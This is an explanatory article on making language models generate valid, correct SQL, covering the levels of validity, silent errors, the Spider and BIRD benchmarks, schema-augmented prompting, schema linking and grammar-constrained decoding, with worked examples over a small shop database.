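# Making language models write database queries that run, and checking that the queries mean what was asked

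## What a generated query must satisfy, and where it can fail

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Computer scientists have worked on it for decades, and large language models now do much of the translating. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists AWS, Databricks and Snowflake among the data platforms that have adopted them. Text-to-SQL is attractive because it lets people who know no SQL query a database directly, but those people cannot read the generated query to check that it answers their question.

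### Tables, schemas and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each column has a name and a data type, and each row is one record. The schema describes the tables, their columns, the data types and the links between tables.

`customers`

| id | name | country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | DE |
| 2 | Ben | FR |

`orders`

| id | customer_id | status | placed_on | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
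| 10 | 1 | paid | 5 March 2026 | 80 |
| 11 | 1 | refunded | 20 March 2026 | 200 |
| 12 | 2 | paid | 7 March 2026 | 90 |

`order_items`

| order_id | product | quantity | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | lamp | 2 | 30 |
| 10 | bulb | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | desk | 1 | 200 |
| 12 | chair | 1 | 90 |

The column `customer_id` in `orders` points to `id` in `customers`, and `order_id` in `order_items` points to `id` in `orders`. Now a manager asks: "How much revenue came from German customers in March 2026?" The company does not count refunds, so the answer is 80. Anna's lamps and bulbs count, the desk she sent back does not, and Ben is in France. The refund rule appears nowhere in the schema. This query gets it right:

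```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.country = 'DE'
  AND o.status <> 'refunded'
  AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01';
```

The `JOIN` line pairs each order with the customer who placed it. The `WHERE` conditions remove every row that isn't relevant to the question, and `SUM` adds up the remaining totals. The letters `o` and `c` are aliases, short table names that work only within this query.

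### How a language model writes a query

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word such as `SELECT`, a fragment such as `_id`, or a single bracket. At each step the model takes the prompt and the tokens it has already written, and computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

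$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, the temperature, controls how far the probabilities spread. A low temperature concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the next step begins, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a whole query $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the product of the steps:

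$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

With sampling, a model can write several different queries for the same question. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026), for example, drew four candidates per question at a temperature of 0.3.

Suppose the model has written `SELECT SUM(o.`. It might give `total` a probability of 0.7 and `amount` 0.2 (the numbers are invented). Sampling would then write `amount` about one time in five, though the shop's database has no such column. The 0.2 arises roughly because many other shops' databases do have one. The probabilities depend on the training text and the prompt, and the model doesn't consult the database when it computes them. Ordinary decoding also can't go back and change a word, so once `amount` is written, the model continues from there.

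### What a grammar can and cannot rule out

Whether a string of characters is SQL at all is a matter of grammar. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines which strings belong to a language, including strings with structures nested inside one another. Five rules are enough for a small fragment of SQL:

```
query → SELECT value FROM ident WHERE test
value → ident | SUM ( ident )
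test  → ident = item | test AND test
item  → 'text' | ( query )
ident → a letter, then any letters, digits or underscores
```

The lower-case words to the left of the arrows are placeholders, and a vertical bar separates alternatives. The capitals, brackets and equals sign stand for themselves, and `'text'` means any string in quotation marks. To produce a sentence of the language, start from `query` and keep replacing placeholders until none remain. Take this one:

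```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = (SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = 'Anna')
```

Here `value` has become `SUM ( ident )`, `test` has become `ident = item`, and `item` has become `( query )`, so the rules apply again inside the brackets. Queries can nest to any depth, and every bracket that opens must close. Simpler kinds of pattern, such as regular expressions in the strict sense, cannot describe such nesting.

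A grammar is "context-free" when the replacements allowed for a placeholder do not depend on the text around it. An `ident` can become any name wherever it occurs, so the five rules also generate `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE colour = 'blue'`, which is valid under this grammar but useless to the shop. The grammars of real databases work on the same principle but are much larger. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has a grammar file of about 20,000 lines, including the program code attached to the rules.

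### Four levels

A generated query must meet four requirements before anyone should rely on its answer: it must parse, use only names that exist, run, and answer the question. PostgreSQL is useful for explaining these requirements because it processes a query in separate stages. According to interdb.jp's *Overview*, part of an online guide to PostgreSQL's internals, a parser turns the text into a tree, an analyzer performs semantic analysis on it, a rewriter applies any stored rules, a planner looks for the most efficient way to fetch the data, and an executor fetches it.

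Syntactic validity means that the query parses under the grammar of its language. This one does not:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total FROM orders AS o;
```

The bracket after `SUM` is never closed, which PostgreSQL classifies as a syntax error (code 42601). The parser can catch this without any information about the shop. PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage* explains that the parser applies fixed rules about the structure of SQL and does not look anything up in the system catalogs, the internal tables that record what the database contains. Catalog lookups can happen only inside a transaction, and the developers did not want to open one before the parser had identified the type of statement.

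Schema validity means that every table, column and alias in the query exists and that the query uses each with a permitted type. The next query parses and then fails:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders AS o;
```

The analyzer finds no `amount` column in `orders` and raises error 42703 (undefined column). A missing table raises 42P01. `WHERE o.total` raises 42804 (datatype mismatch) because `o.total` is a number, not a true-or-false condition. Such mistakes seem to cause most execution failures. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis of 4,602 incorrect queries from four systems, which attributed over 80% of execution failures to schema errors.

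Execution success means that the database runs the query without an error. A query with correct grammar and real column names can still fail partway through, because some errors depend on the data. For example, a query that divides a country's total sales by its number of refunded orders works for Germany but fails for France with error 22012, division by zero, because France has no refunded orders. Other queries take too long. The evaluation of *ReToolSQL* (2026), a Text-to-SQL system that uses reinforcement learning, allowed each query 30 seconds. PostgreSQL returns code 57014 when a query is cancelled.

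Semantic correctness means that the query answers the user's question on any data the database could hold. The query `SELECT 80;` parses, contains no wrong names, runs, and returns the right figure for the shop's current data, but it will be wrong after Anna's next March order. PostgreSQL cannot check semantic correctness at any stage, because it receives only the SQL and not the manager's question.

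Published papers classify these failures in other ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. Chen and colleagues count a query as a syntax error if the database engine rejects it and as a semantic error if it runs but returns wrong data. Their syntax errors include some mistakes in names. For example, Snowflake, a commercial database, converts unquoted names to capitals, so a query that omits the quotation marks around a mixed-case column name refers to a column that does not exist. *SafeQL* (2026) groups schema and type violations as "execution errors". *SQL-of-Thought* (2025) has finer categories, with separate ones for malformed SQL, missing or ambiguous columns, and faulty joins, including joins to tables the query does not need. A "syntax pass rate" may therefore also measure schema validity, but it never measures semantic correctness.

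### Queries that run and are wrong

A silent error is a query that runs without complaint and returns a wrong answer. It takes very little to turn the correct query into one. Leave out the refund condition:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.country = 'DE'
  AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01';
-- result: 280
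```

The query adds 200 for the returned desk. A competent analyst in their first week at the company could have written the same query, because it breaks a business convention that the tables do not record.

The next query keeps the refund condition and adds a join to `order_items`, perhaps because revenue sounds like something to do with products:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
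JOIN order_items AS i ON i.order_id = o.id
WHERE c.country = 'DE'
  AND o.status <> 'refunded'
  AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01';
-- result: 160
```

A join returns one row for every matching pair. Order 10 has two lines, lamps and bulbs, so it appears twice, each time with its full total of 80. With `'FR'` in place of `'DE'`, the same faulty query returns the correct total, 90, because Ben's order happens to have only one line, so a test on France alone would not reveal the error.

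The remaining mistake concerns a stored value:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.country = 'Germany'
  AND o.status <> 'refunded'
  AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01'
  AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01';
-- result: NULL
```

The column holds `DE`, so no row passes the filter. The query returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, because the sum of no rows is null, not zero, according to PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions*. The database raises no error. *SafeQL* notes that standard database systems accept an empty result as normal, although many benchmarks treat it as a mistake. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes queries that run but return only zeros, NULLs or nothing as a common class of error across the models it covers. These errors often occurred because the model lacked information about the values in the columns,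 even where it had interpreted the schema correctly.

These mistakes also occur together. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the question was how many clients with accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch were women. The generated query searched for the gender `'Female'` where the database has `'F'`, and it got the branch name wrong, so it returned 0 instead of 26. It also went through a table it did not need and matched client numbers against account numbers, which identify different things, so correcting both values would still have produced 23. I doubt that 23 would make anybody suspicious, though a zero might.

 

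Silent errors are not rare either. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 113 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark that imitates company databases. After rounds of repair, 96.24% of its candidate queries were valid SQL, but only 61.95% returned the right result.

### Spider, BIRD and execution accuracy

Counting errors like these requires a set of questions with known answers, and two such sets have become standard. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,181 questions over 200 databases. It uses different databases for training and testing so that a model cannot succeed by memorising queries. It excludes vague questions and those that need knowledge from outside the database, so it would have excluded the revenue question, which depends on an unwritten refund rule.

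*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a test with 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 larger and messier databases, 33.4 gigabytes in all. BIRD supplies notes of outside knowledge, such as that `'F'` stands for female. People scored 92.96% with the notes and 72.37% without them.

Both collections pair each question with a reference query, which serves as the right answer. For BIRD, two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question, and experts settled cases where the results differed. Comparing a generated query with the reference word by word would be too strict, because differently written queries can both be right. For example, in the shop, adding up quantity times price over the lines of Anna's paid order also gives 80. Yu and colleagues compared queries clause by clause, ignoring order within a clause, but acknowledged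 that even this could mark a correct query wrong if its structure was unexpected.

Execution accuracy compares results instead. It is the share of generated queries whose result equals the reference query's result on the benchmark's database. If $V_n$ is the result of the reference query for question $n$, and $\hat{V}_n$ the result of the generated one, Li and colleagues define it over $N$ questions as

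$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two results are identical and 0 if they differ. The evaluation of *ReToolSQL* follows BIRD's official procedure: run both queries on the same database, convert each result to an unordered set of rows, and accept the generated query only if the sets match exactly.

The reference result for the revenue question is a single row containing 80. Queries that return 280, 160 or NULL all score 0, as do those with the unclosed bracket and the invented column. Execution accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish an error message that any user would notice from a doubled order that most would miss. It can also pass a wrong query whose result happens to match, such as `SELECT 80;` here.

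In 2023, GPT-4 was the best plain model that Li and colleagues tested, with an execution accuracy of 54.89% on BIRD's test questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) presents ReViSQL, the first system to reach the human level of 92.96% on expert-verified versions of BIRD. The human figure comes from BIRD's original test set, so the two scores are not based on the same set of questions. An accuracy of 92.96% still means a wrong result for about one question in fourteen.

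## Describing the database in the prompt

A model that has written `SELECT SUM(o.` may continue with the invented column `amount` because its prompt doesn't describe the shop's tables. Schema-augmented prompting adds that description. An ordinary program collects the schema, sample values and definitions, and puts them before the question in the prompt. The method works with any model because it doesn't change the model.

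### Building the prompt

The program can read table names, column names, types and keys from the database's own catalogue. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which covers Oracle databases, does this at run time, so the prompt keeps up with changes to the tables. Business definitions usually have to come from people. For the shop, the finished prompt could look like this:

```
Write one PostgreSQL query that answers the question.
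Return only the query.

CREATE TABLE customers (
  id integer PRIMARY KEY,
  name text,
  country text      -- two-letter country code, e.g. 'DE', 'FR'
);
CREATE TABLE orders (
  id integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer REFERENCES customers(id),
  status text,      -- 'paid' or 'refunded'
  placed_on date,
  total numeric     -- value of the whole order
);
CREATE TABLE order_items (   -- one or more rows per order
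  order_id integer REFERENCES orders(id),
  product text,
  quantity integer,
  price numeric     -- price of one unit
);

Definition: revenue is the sum of orders.total,
leaving out refunded orders.

Example question: How many orders came from France in March 2026?
Example query:
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders AS o JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.country = 'FR'
  AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01' AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01';

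Question: How much revenue came from German customers in March 2026?
```

The column lists make the model far more likely to write `total` than `amount`. The `REFERENCES` clauses show which columns link the tables, and this helps prevent joins on the wrong columns, as in the bank example. The comment beside `order_items` warns against the join that doubled Anna's total.

Column descriptions clarify ambiguous names. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) gives the example of an integer column that might hold a count or a yes-or-no flag. Sample values show how the database writes its data, and here seeing `DE` corrects the search for `'Germany'`. When a column has thousands of different values, the program has to choose which to show. If it chooses them with a keyword search, "German" would not match `DE`, so the description "two-letter country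 code" is useful even when samples are included.

Sample values can't show whether a company's revenue figure includes refunds. The values `'paid'` and `'refunded'` reveal that refunds exist, and a strong model might guess that revenue excludes them, but another company could count them, so the prompt needs the written definition. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* reports that BIRD's notes of outside knowledge raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89%, which gives an idea of how much such definitions help. Both the result and the model are old, but newer models have no better access to a company's unwritten rules.

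The worked example shows how the company writes its queries, including the date range that starts on the first of one month and ends before the first of the next. Systems with many stored examples usually select those that resemble the current question. Selecting examples was a main line of research on prompts in 2023, when a method called DAIL-SQL chose examples for each question and scored 54.76% on BIRD's development questions with GPT-4, against 46.35% for GPT-4 alone. Researchers also compared ways of writing the schema, in plain sentences or in code like the `CREATE TABLE` statements above, and found that the choice could affect accuracy considerably.

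Stored examples go out of date. *XPERT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied 712,222 queries that Microsoft engineers wrote in KQL, the company's language for searching logs. In an average month, over 60% of the queries followed templates that had not appeared in earlier months, even within the same service.

### How much description helps

*MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this work. Its program finds the smallest and largest value of every numerical column and has a language model summarise the format of 200 sampled text values. It also looks for dependencies between columns, which help decide whether a query must remove duplicates. A language model then turns the findings into a short description. For a forum's `ViewCount` column, the description states that it counts views of a post, that more views mean a more popular post, and that values range from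 1 to 175,495.

These fuller descriptions raised execution accuracy on BIRD's development questions from 66.56% to 69.36% when the system wrote one query per question. Removing formats and ranges lowered accuracy the most, from 67.5% to 62.0% on a smaller set of questions. A format note can prevent the same problem as with `'Germany'`, such as a search for charter number `'40'` in a column that stores it as `'0040'`.

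Adding row counts, counts of missing values or value lengths to the prompt lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. Differences that small could be chance, but they give no reason to include every available statistic. Preparing one database took about an hour and cost 23 cents, and the descriptions can be reused for every later question.

### Effects on invented names and failed queries

The effect on invented names is much larger than 2.8 points. In *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), nine models wrote KQL for 230 questions about security logs. Five were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters. The first prompt contained only the question and an instruction to write KQL. The second added the nine tables whose descriptions were closest to the question, some column values and two worked examples. Microsoft's parser checked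 both the syntax and the names. The table gives results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Syntactically valid, question only | Syntactically valid, with context | Schema-valid, question only | Schema-valid, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 44.3% | 77.1% | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% | 64.1% | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 81.0% | 86.2% | 2.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 96.1% | 27.4% | 87.8% |
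| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 86.1% |

Small models could often write something that looked like KQL, but almost none of it referred to real columns. With the database described in the prompt, all nine models got names right more often, but four got worse at syntax. The longer prompts raised GPT-4o's bill for the 230 questions from $0.14 to $3.00.

The schema does not account for all of these gains, because the second set-up also included worked examples and a program that replaced nearly correct names with real ones. Another of the experiments isolates the schema's effect better. Muzammil and colleagues had DeepSeek Coder draft each query and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model, correct it. When the corrector's prompt included the schema, 90.6% of the final queries were schema-valid. Without it, only 53.7% were, below the 75.3% that DeepSeek Coder reached on its own with the same style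 of prompt. A corrector without the schema could apparently replace real names with invented ones.

Telling a model to respect the schema is much less effective than giving it the schema. A few tips on common syntax errors and an instruction not to invent names raised DeepSeek Coder's schema validity from 71.0% to 75.3%. When Muzammil and colleagues then added stricter rules, including one to use only the columns explicitly listed, it fell to 60.0% and undefined-column errors became more frequent.

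In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, Saju and Azim (2026) generated queries in two other languages for searching security logs, those of IBM QRadar and Google SecOps. General-purpose models were presumably trained on far less text in these languages than in SQL. The prompt therefore includes excerpts from the platform's documentation, stored queries whose descriptions resemble the request, and lists of the keywords, functions and field names that the platform accepts. With GPT-4o, 88% of the generated queries ran without modification.

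Saju and Azim compared the system with plain models that lacked this material, and report only that "nearly all" of the plain models' queries needed manual changes. They give neither a percentage nor the number of test queries, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though it must be large. Saju, Page and colleagues (2025), in *SynRAG*, tested an earlier version of the system on 40 threat descriptions and got similar results. The system's queries ran unchanged in 85% of cases, while every query from the plain models needed editing.

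Saju and Azim call their lists "hard constraints", but the lists are text in a prompt, and the model can still write a word that is not on them. A query that runs may also have lost part of its intended meaning. In one of SynRAG's examples, an expert's query lists network connections from the last day. SynRAG's version adds conditions that drop every connection with a missing user name, address, port or byte count. Saju and colleagues regard the added conditions as making the query more robust, but an analyst looking for an intruder may well want the connections with no user name. SynRAG's prompt also tells the model either to leave a comment when a field is missing or to replace the field with the closest match, which helps the query run but can change its meaning.

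### Choosing which tables to include

The shop's schema fits on one page, but a company's can run to hundreds of tables, and the model has to process the whole prompt for every question. Schema linking selects the relevant tables and columns before the model writes the query. Early systems matched words in the question against names in the schema, and later ones trained neural networks to do the linking, according to *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024). Recent systems use a language model. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) has the model list the relevant columns and, separately, write a draft query, from which it extracts the columns used. It also searches the stored values for matches with the question.

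For the revenue question, a linker could safely drop `order_items`, which would shorten the prompt and remove the table that caused the doubled total. But `status` also looks irrelevant to a question about revenue, Germany and March. If the linker drops it, the model cannot write the refund condition, and its query will return 280. Linking prompts therefore tend to favour keeping tables and columns. The one printed in *From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026) tells the model to keep every key and any column whose relevance is uncertain.

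Until 2024, most studies found that schema linking improved accuracy. Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Death of Schema Linking?*, disputed this for strong models. They tested twelve models on a tenth of BIRD's development questions, roughly 150. With the full schema, about 95% of the columns in the prompt were irrelevant, but no needed column was missing. Their most aggressive linker cut the irrelevant share to about 10%, but it kept every needed column for only 77% of the questions. For the other 23%, the model could not write a correct query because the prompt lacked at least one needed column.

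Weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B still gained from some form of linking, because irrelevant columns had confused them more than losing needed ones hurt. Strong models lost accuracy. Adding the aggressive linker to the best complete system lowered its score from 67.35% to 62.58%, or about seven questions. Maamari and colleagues concluded that state-of-the-art models no longer need linking if the schema fits into the context window, the most text a model can process at once.

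For small databases, that conclusion has held up fairly well. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found no linking method that significantly improved accuracy on BIRD, and linking saved few tokens, for example reducing the count from 421 to 355 per question. Wang and colleagues reported an increase from 58.67% to 66.56% when they added linking to GPT-4o. But their linking step also added sample values relevant to the question, so the pruning may not explain the increase.

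Spider 2.0-Snow is a better test of large schemas, since its databases have 812 columns on average. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EviLink*, compared eight linkers on 517 of its questions and gave each linker's selection to the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. Their own linker, EviLink, first has a model propose up to four different plans for the query. Shop revenue, for instance, could come from `orders.total` or from quantity times price in `order_items`. Columns that every plan uses stay in. For columns that only some plans use, the model looks up sample values or statistics before it decides, and unresolved columns also stay in. Five of the eight linkers show the pattern:

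| Linker | Questions with every needed column kept | Share of supplied columns that were needed | Tokens per question for linking | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviLink | 93.04% | 26.04% | 116,550 | 39.07% |
| APEX-SQL | 80.85% | 47.50% | 580,800 | 38.49% |
| RSL-SQL | 79.50% | 24.71% | 240,340 | 36.75% |
| AutoLink | 73.11% | 8.00% | 77,930 | 32.88% |
| TA-SQL | 42.94% | 70.02% | 157,410 | 30.37% |

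"Needed" here means used in the reference query, so a linker can drop a needed column and still leave enough for a different correct query. EviLink kept all the needed columns on 12 percentage points more of the questions than APEX-SQL, but this led to only three more correct answers. AutoLink kept them far more often than TA-SQL but scored only 2.5 points higher, probably because 92% of what it supplied was clutter. Clutter still seems to hurt a mid-sized model in 2026. Zheng and colleagues did not run the same model with the full schema, so their results show which linkers did better, but not whether using a linker is better than supplying the full schema.

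A version of EviLink with full statistics for every column throughout used about two million tokens per question, compared with 91,000 for the selective version, and kept the needed columns no more often.

The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow rose from 23.8% at its release to 96.7% in September 2026, so large schemas alone no longer defeat the best systems. But the benchmark may be easier to search than a real company's database. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) found that at least two thirds of Spider 2.0-Snow's tables are copies of another table for a different date, region or version. When tables repeat like this, their descriptions can also be compressed instead of pruned. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (2026) describes each group of similar tables once, as a template that a program can expand again, so no column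 is lost.

Tomitsuka and colleagues built a simulated food-delivery company with 235 interdependent tables. The model works as an agent that explores the tables step by step instead of starting from a fixed selection. The strongest of 14 models solved 34.8% of the tasks. Models often analysed the wrong quantity, but many tasks also require forecasts or decisions, so poor choice of tables explains only part of the failures. For now, it is sensible to send the whole schema when it is small, and to select tables generously and let the model look up more when it is large.

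### Why errors remain

Even a prompt with the right tables may not lead to the right filter. Muzammil and colleagues also tested their two-model system on 83 queries that security practitioners had written for their own use. The system's queries were schema-valid 83.1% of the time, but the values they searched for, such as addresses and file names, barely overlapped with those in the practitioners' queries. The average overlap score was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure also penalises harmless additions, but that can't fully explain such a low score. The system left sample values out of its prompts to save tokens, and many of the values that practitioners search for would not be in a schema anyway. A query with the wrong address returns nothing, which an analyst could mistake for a sign that nothing is wrong.

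A prompt also cannot guarantee that the names will be valid. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. A good prompt might reduce the probability of the invalid name `amount` from 0.2 to 0.01, but not to zero. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee valid names either, because the highest-scoring token may be wrong.

Small probabilities also add up over a query. If a query needs ten names and each has an independent 1% chance of being invalid, the chance of at least one invalid name is

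$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or nearly one query in ten. These numbers are invented, but the best KQL system that Muzammil and colleagues tested did leave 9.4% of its queries schema-invalid. Ruling such names out altogether requires a program that intervenes while the model is writing, with a grammar that contains the schema's names.

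## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

In grammar-constrained decoding, a program blocks every token that can't lead to a valid string under the grammar before each token is chosen, and the decoding rule picks from the rest. Like schema-augmented prompting, this leaves the model unchanged, but the program has to change the model's token probabilities at every step. A company that runs its own model can do this for any grammar, while customers of a commercial model depend on what the provider offers.

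### The algorithm

The program runs a parser alongside the model. The parser reads the text piece by piece and keeps track of which grammar rules are still unfinished, for example that a bracket is open. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *SynCode*, give the general procedure for masked generation as a loop. With a grammar as the source of the mask, it looks like this:

```
text  ← empty
state ← parser at the start of the grammar
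repeat
    p ← model's probabilities for the next token, given prompt and text
    for every token i in the vocabulary
        mask[i] ← 1 if some valid query begins with text + i, otherwise 0
    mask[END] ← 1 if text is already a complete valid query, otherwise 0
    multiply each p[i] by mask[i]
    divide each p[i] by the sum of all p
    pick a token from p, by greedy decoding or sampling
    if the token is END, return text
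    append the token to text
    advance state over the token's characters
```

The list of ones and zeros is the token mask. If $m_i$ is its entry for token $i$ and $p_i$ the model's probability, the new probability is

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

The denominator is the feasible mass, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If it is 0.4, dividing by it multiplies each allowed token's probability by 2.5, so the probabilities add up to 1 again. Many engines get the same result by setting the scores of blocked tokens to minus infinity before converting the scores to probabilities.

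A text is a valid beginning if at least one valid query starts with it. The empty text is a valid beginning, and every allowed token turns one valid beginning into another. The end token is allowed only when the text is a complete query, so any text that finishes with it must parse. Generation can't get stuck as long as the vocabulary includes each character as its own token, because a valid beginning is either already complete or has at least one possible next character. But the rules don't force the model to stop, since it could add `AND` conditions forever.

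### Eight steps of a query

A shortened version of the revenue query fits the five-rule grammar given earlier:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid'
```

It adds up all paid orders, whatever the country or month. In the trace below, the probabilities are invented, unlisted tokens have a probability of zero, and decoding is greedy. `SELECT`, `SUM`, `FROM`, `WHERE` and `AND` are reserved words, so they cannot be used as names.

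| Step | Text so far | Model's probabilities | Blocked | Feasible mass | After masking | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | `Here` 0.6, `SELECT` 0.4 | `Here` | 0.4 | `SELECT` 1 | `SELECT` |
| 2 | `SELECT` | `SUM` 0.8, `total` 0.1, `*` 0.1 | `*` | 0.9 | `SUM` 0.89, `total` 0.11 | `SUM` |
| 3 | `SELECT SUM` | `(` 0.9, `;` 0.1 | `;` | 0.9 | `(` 1 | `(` |
| 4 | `SELECT SUM(` | `total` 0.7, `amount` 0.2, `*` 0.1 | `*` | 0.9 | `total` 0.78, `amount` 0.22 | `total` |
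| 5 | `SELECT SUM(total` | `FROM` 0.6, `)` 0.4 | `FROM` | 0.4 | `)` 1 | `)` |
| 6 | `SELECT SUM(total)` | `FROM` 0.9, `;` 0.1 | `;` | 0.9 | `FROM` 1 | `FROM` |
| 7 | `… FROM` | `orders` 0.9, `(` 0.1 | `(` | 0.9 | `orders` 1 | `orders` |
| 8 | `… FROM orders` | END 0.6, `WHERE` 0.4 | END | 0.4 | `WHERE` 1 | `WHERE` |

The mask overrides the model's first choice in steps 1, 5 and 8. In step 1, it blocks an introduction such as "Here is the query", which a database would reject. In step 5, it prevents the unclosed bracket that PostgreSQL reports as a syntax error.

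Step 8 is more doubtful, because the five rules require every query to have a `WHERE` condition. Here that happens to help, since the condition removes Anna's refund. The condition is optional in full SQL, so a complete grammar would have let the query end without it and return 370, the total of all three orders. But for a question about all orders, the five-rule grammar would have forced the query to include an unwanted condition.

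In step 4, the grammar accepts any name, so it doesn't block the invented column `amount`. The column's probability rises slightly, from 0.2 to 0.22.

After step 8 the model writes `status`, `=` and `'paid'`. The end token becomes available only then, along with `AND` for a further condition.

### Tokens that do not match the grammar

In the trace, each token matched one of the grammar's terminals, which are the keywords, names, brackets and other marks that the rules arrange. But a model's vocabulary is fixed before anyone chooses a grammar, so its tokens often don't line up with the terminals. This is called token misalignment. For example, the single token `);` contains two terminals, a closing bracket and the semicolon that ends the statement. The name `customer_id` is one terminal but may be split into two tokens, `customer` and `_id`.

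The parser often has to handle half-finished words. For example, the text `SELECT SUM` could continue with a bracket, or with the letters `MARY` to become a column called `SUMMARY`. The engine, the program that computes the masks, must keep both readings open until the next characters show which is correct. Ugare and colleagues call the undecided ending the remainder.

An engine can block too few tokens, which lets the model write invalid queries, or too many. For example, an engine that allows only tokens containing exactly one terminal blocks `);`, so the model has to write `)` and `;` separately. The finished text is the same, but the model may rarely have seen that sequence of tokens in training, which can distort its later choices. Ugare and colleagues built an engine called SynCode and proved that it never blocks a valid token. Under certain conditions, it also blocks every invalid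 one.

### Checking a whole vocabulary at every step

A model's vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more, and the mask needs an entry for each. If the parser took a microsecond to test one token, testing 100,000 would take 100 milliseconds per step. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, needs about 16 milliseconds to produce a token on a data-centre GPU, so the parser would take about six times as long as the model.

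PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) brought the technique to general pretrained language models writing SQL. It avoided most of the computation by testing only a few of the most probable tokens at each step, and it also checked names against the database's schema. With PICARD, the three-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model reached 79.3% execution accuracy on Spider's development questions, up from 74.4% without it. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the model was small by current standards and made many mistakes that newer models rarely make.

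Later engines cover the whole vocabulary by doing most of the computation in advance. The simplest case is a regular expression, such as the rule that a name is a letter followed by any number of letters, digits or underscores. A finite automaton can check this pattern by reading one character at a time and moving between a fixed set of states. In state A, it accepts only a letter, which moves it to state B. In state B, it stays there for each letter, digit or underscore, and any other character ends the name.

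Before generation begins, a program can run every token through the automaton from every state and store which tokens are allowed. For example, `total` is allowed from both state A and state B, but `_id` is allowed only from state B. During generation, the engine only has to look up the mask for the current state, which stores one bit per token. A mask for 100,000 tokens takes 12.5 kilobytes, so a thousand states need only 12.5 megabytes. Outlines, an open-source engine from 2023, works on this principle. Its weakness is that large patterns have very many states to prepare.

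A finite automaton can't handle queries nested to any depth, because its fixed number of states lets it count open brackets only up to a fixed number. A pushdown automaton also has a stack, a list that it adds an entry to when it enters a nested structure and removes the latest entry from when it leaves. In `customer_id = (SELECT id …`, it adds an entry at the opening bracket to record that the outer query is unfinished, and removes that entry at the matching closing bracket. But because the stack can grow without limit, its possible contents are infinite, and no program can compute a mask for each of them beforehand.

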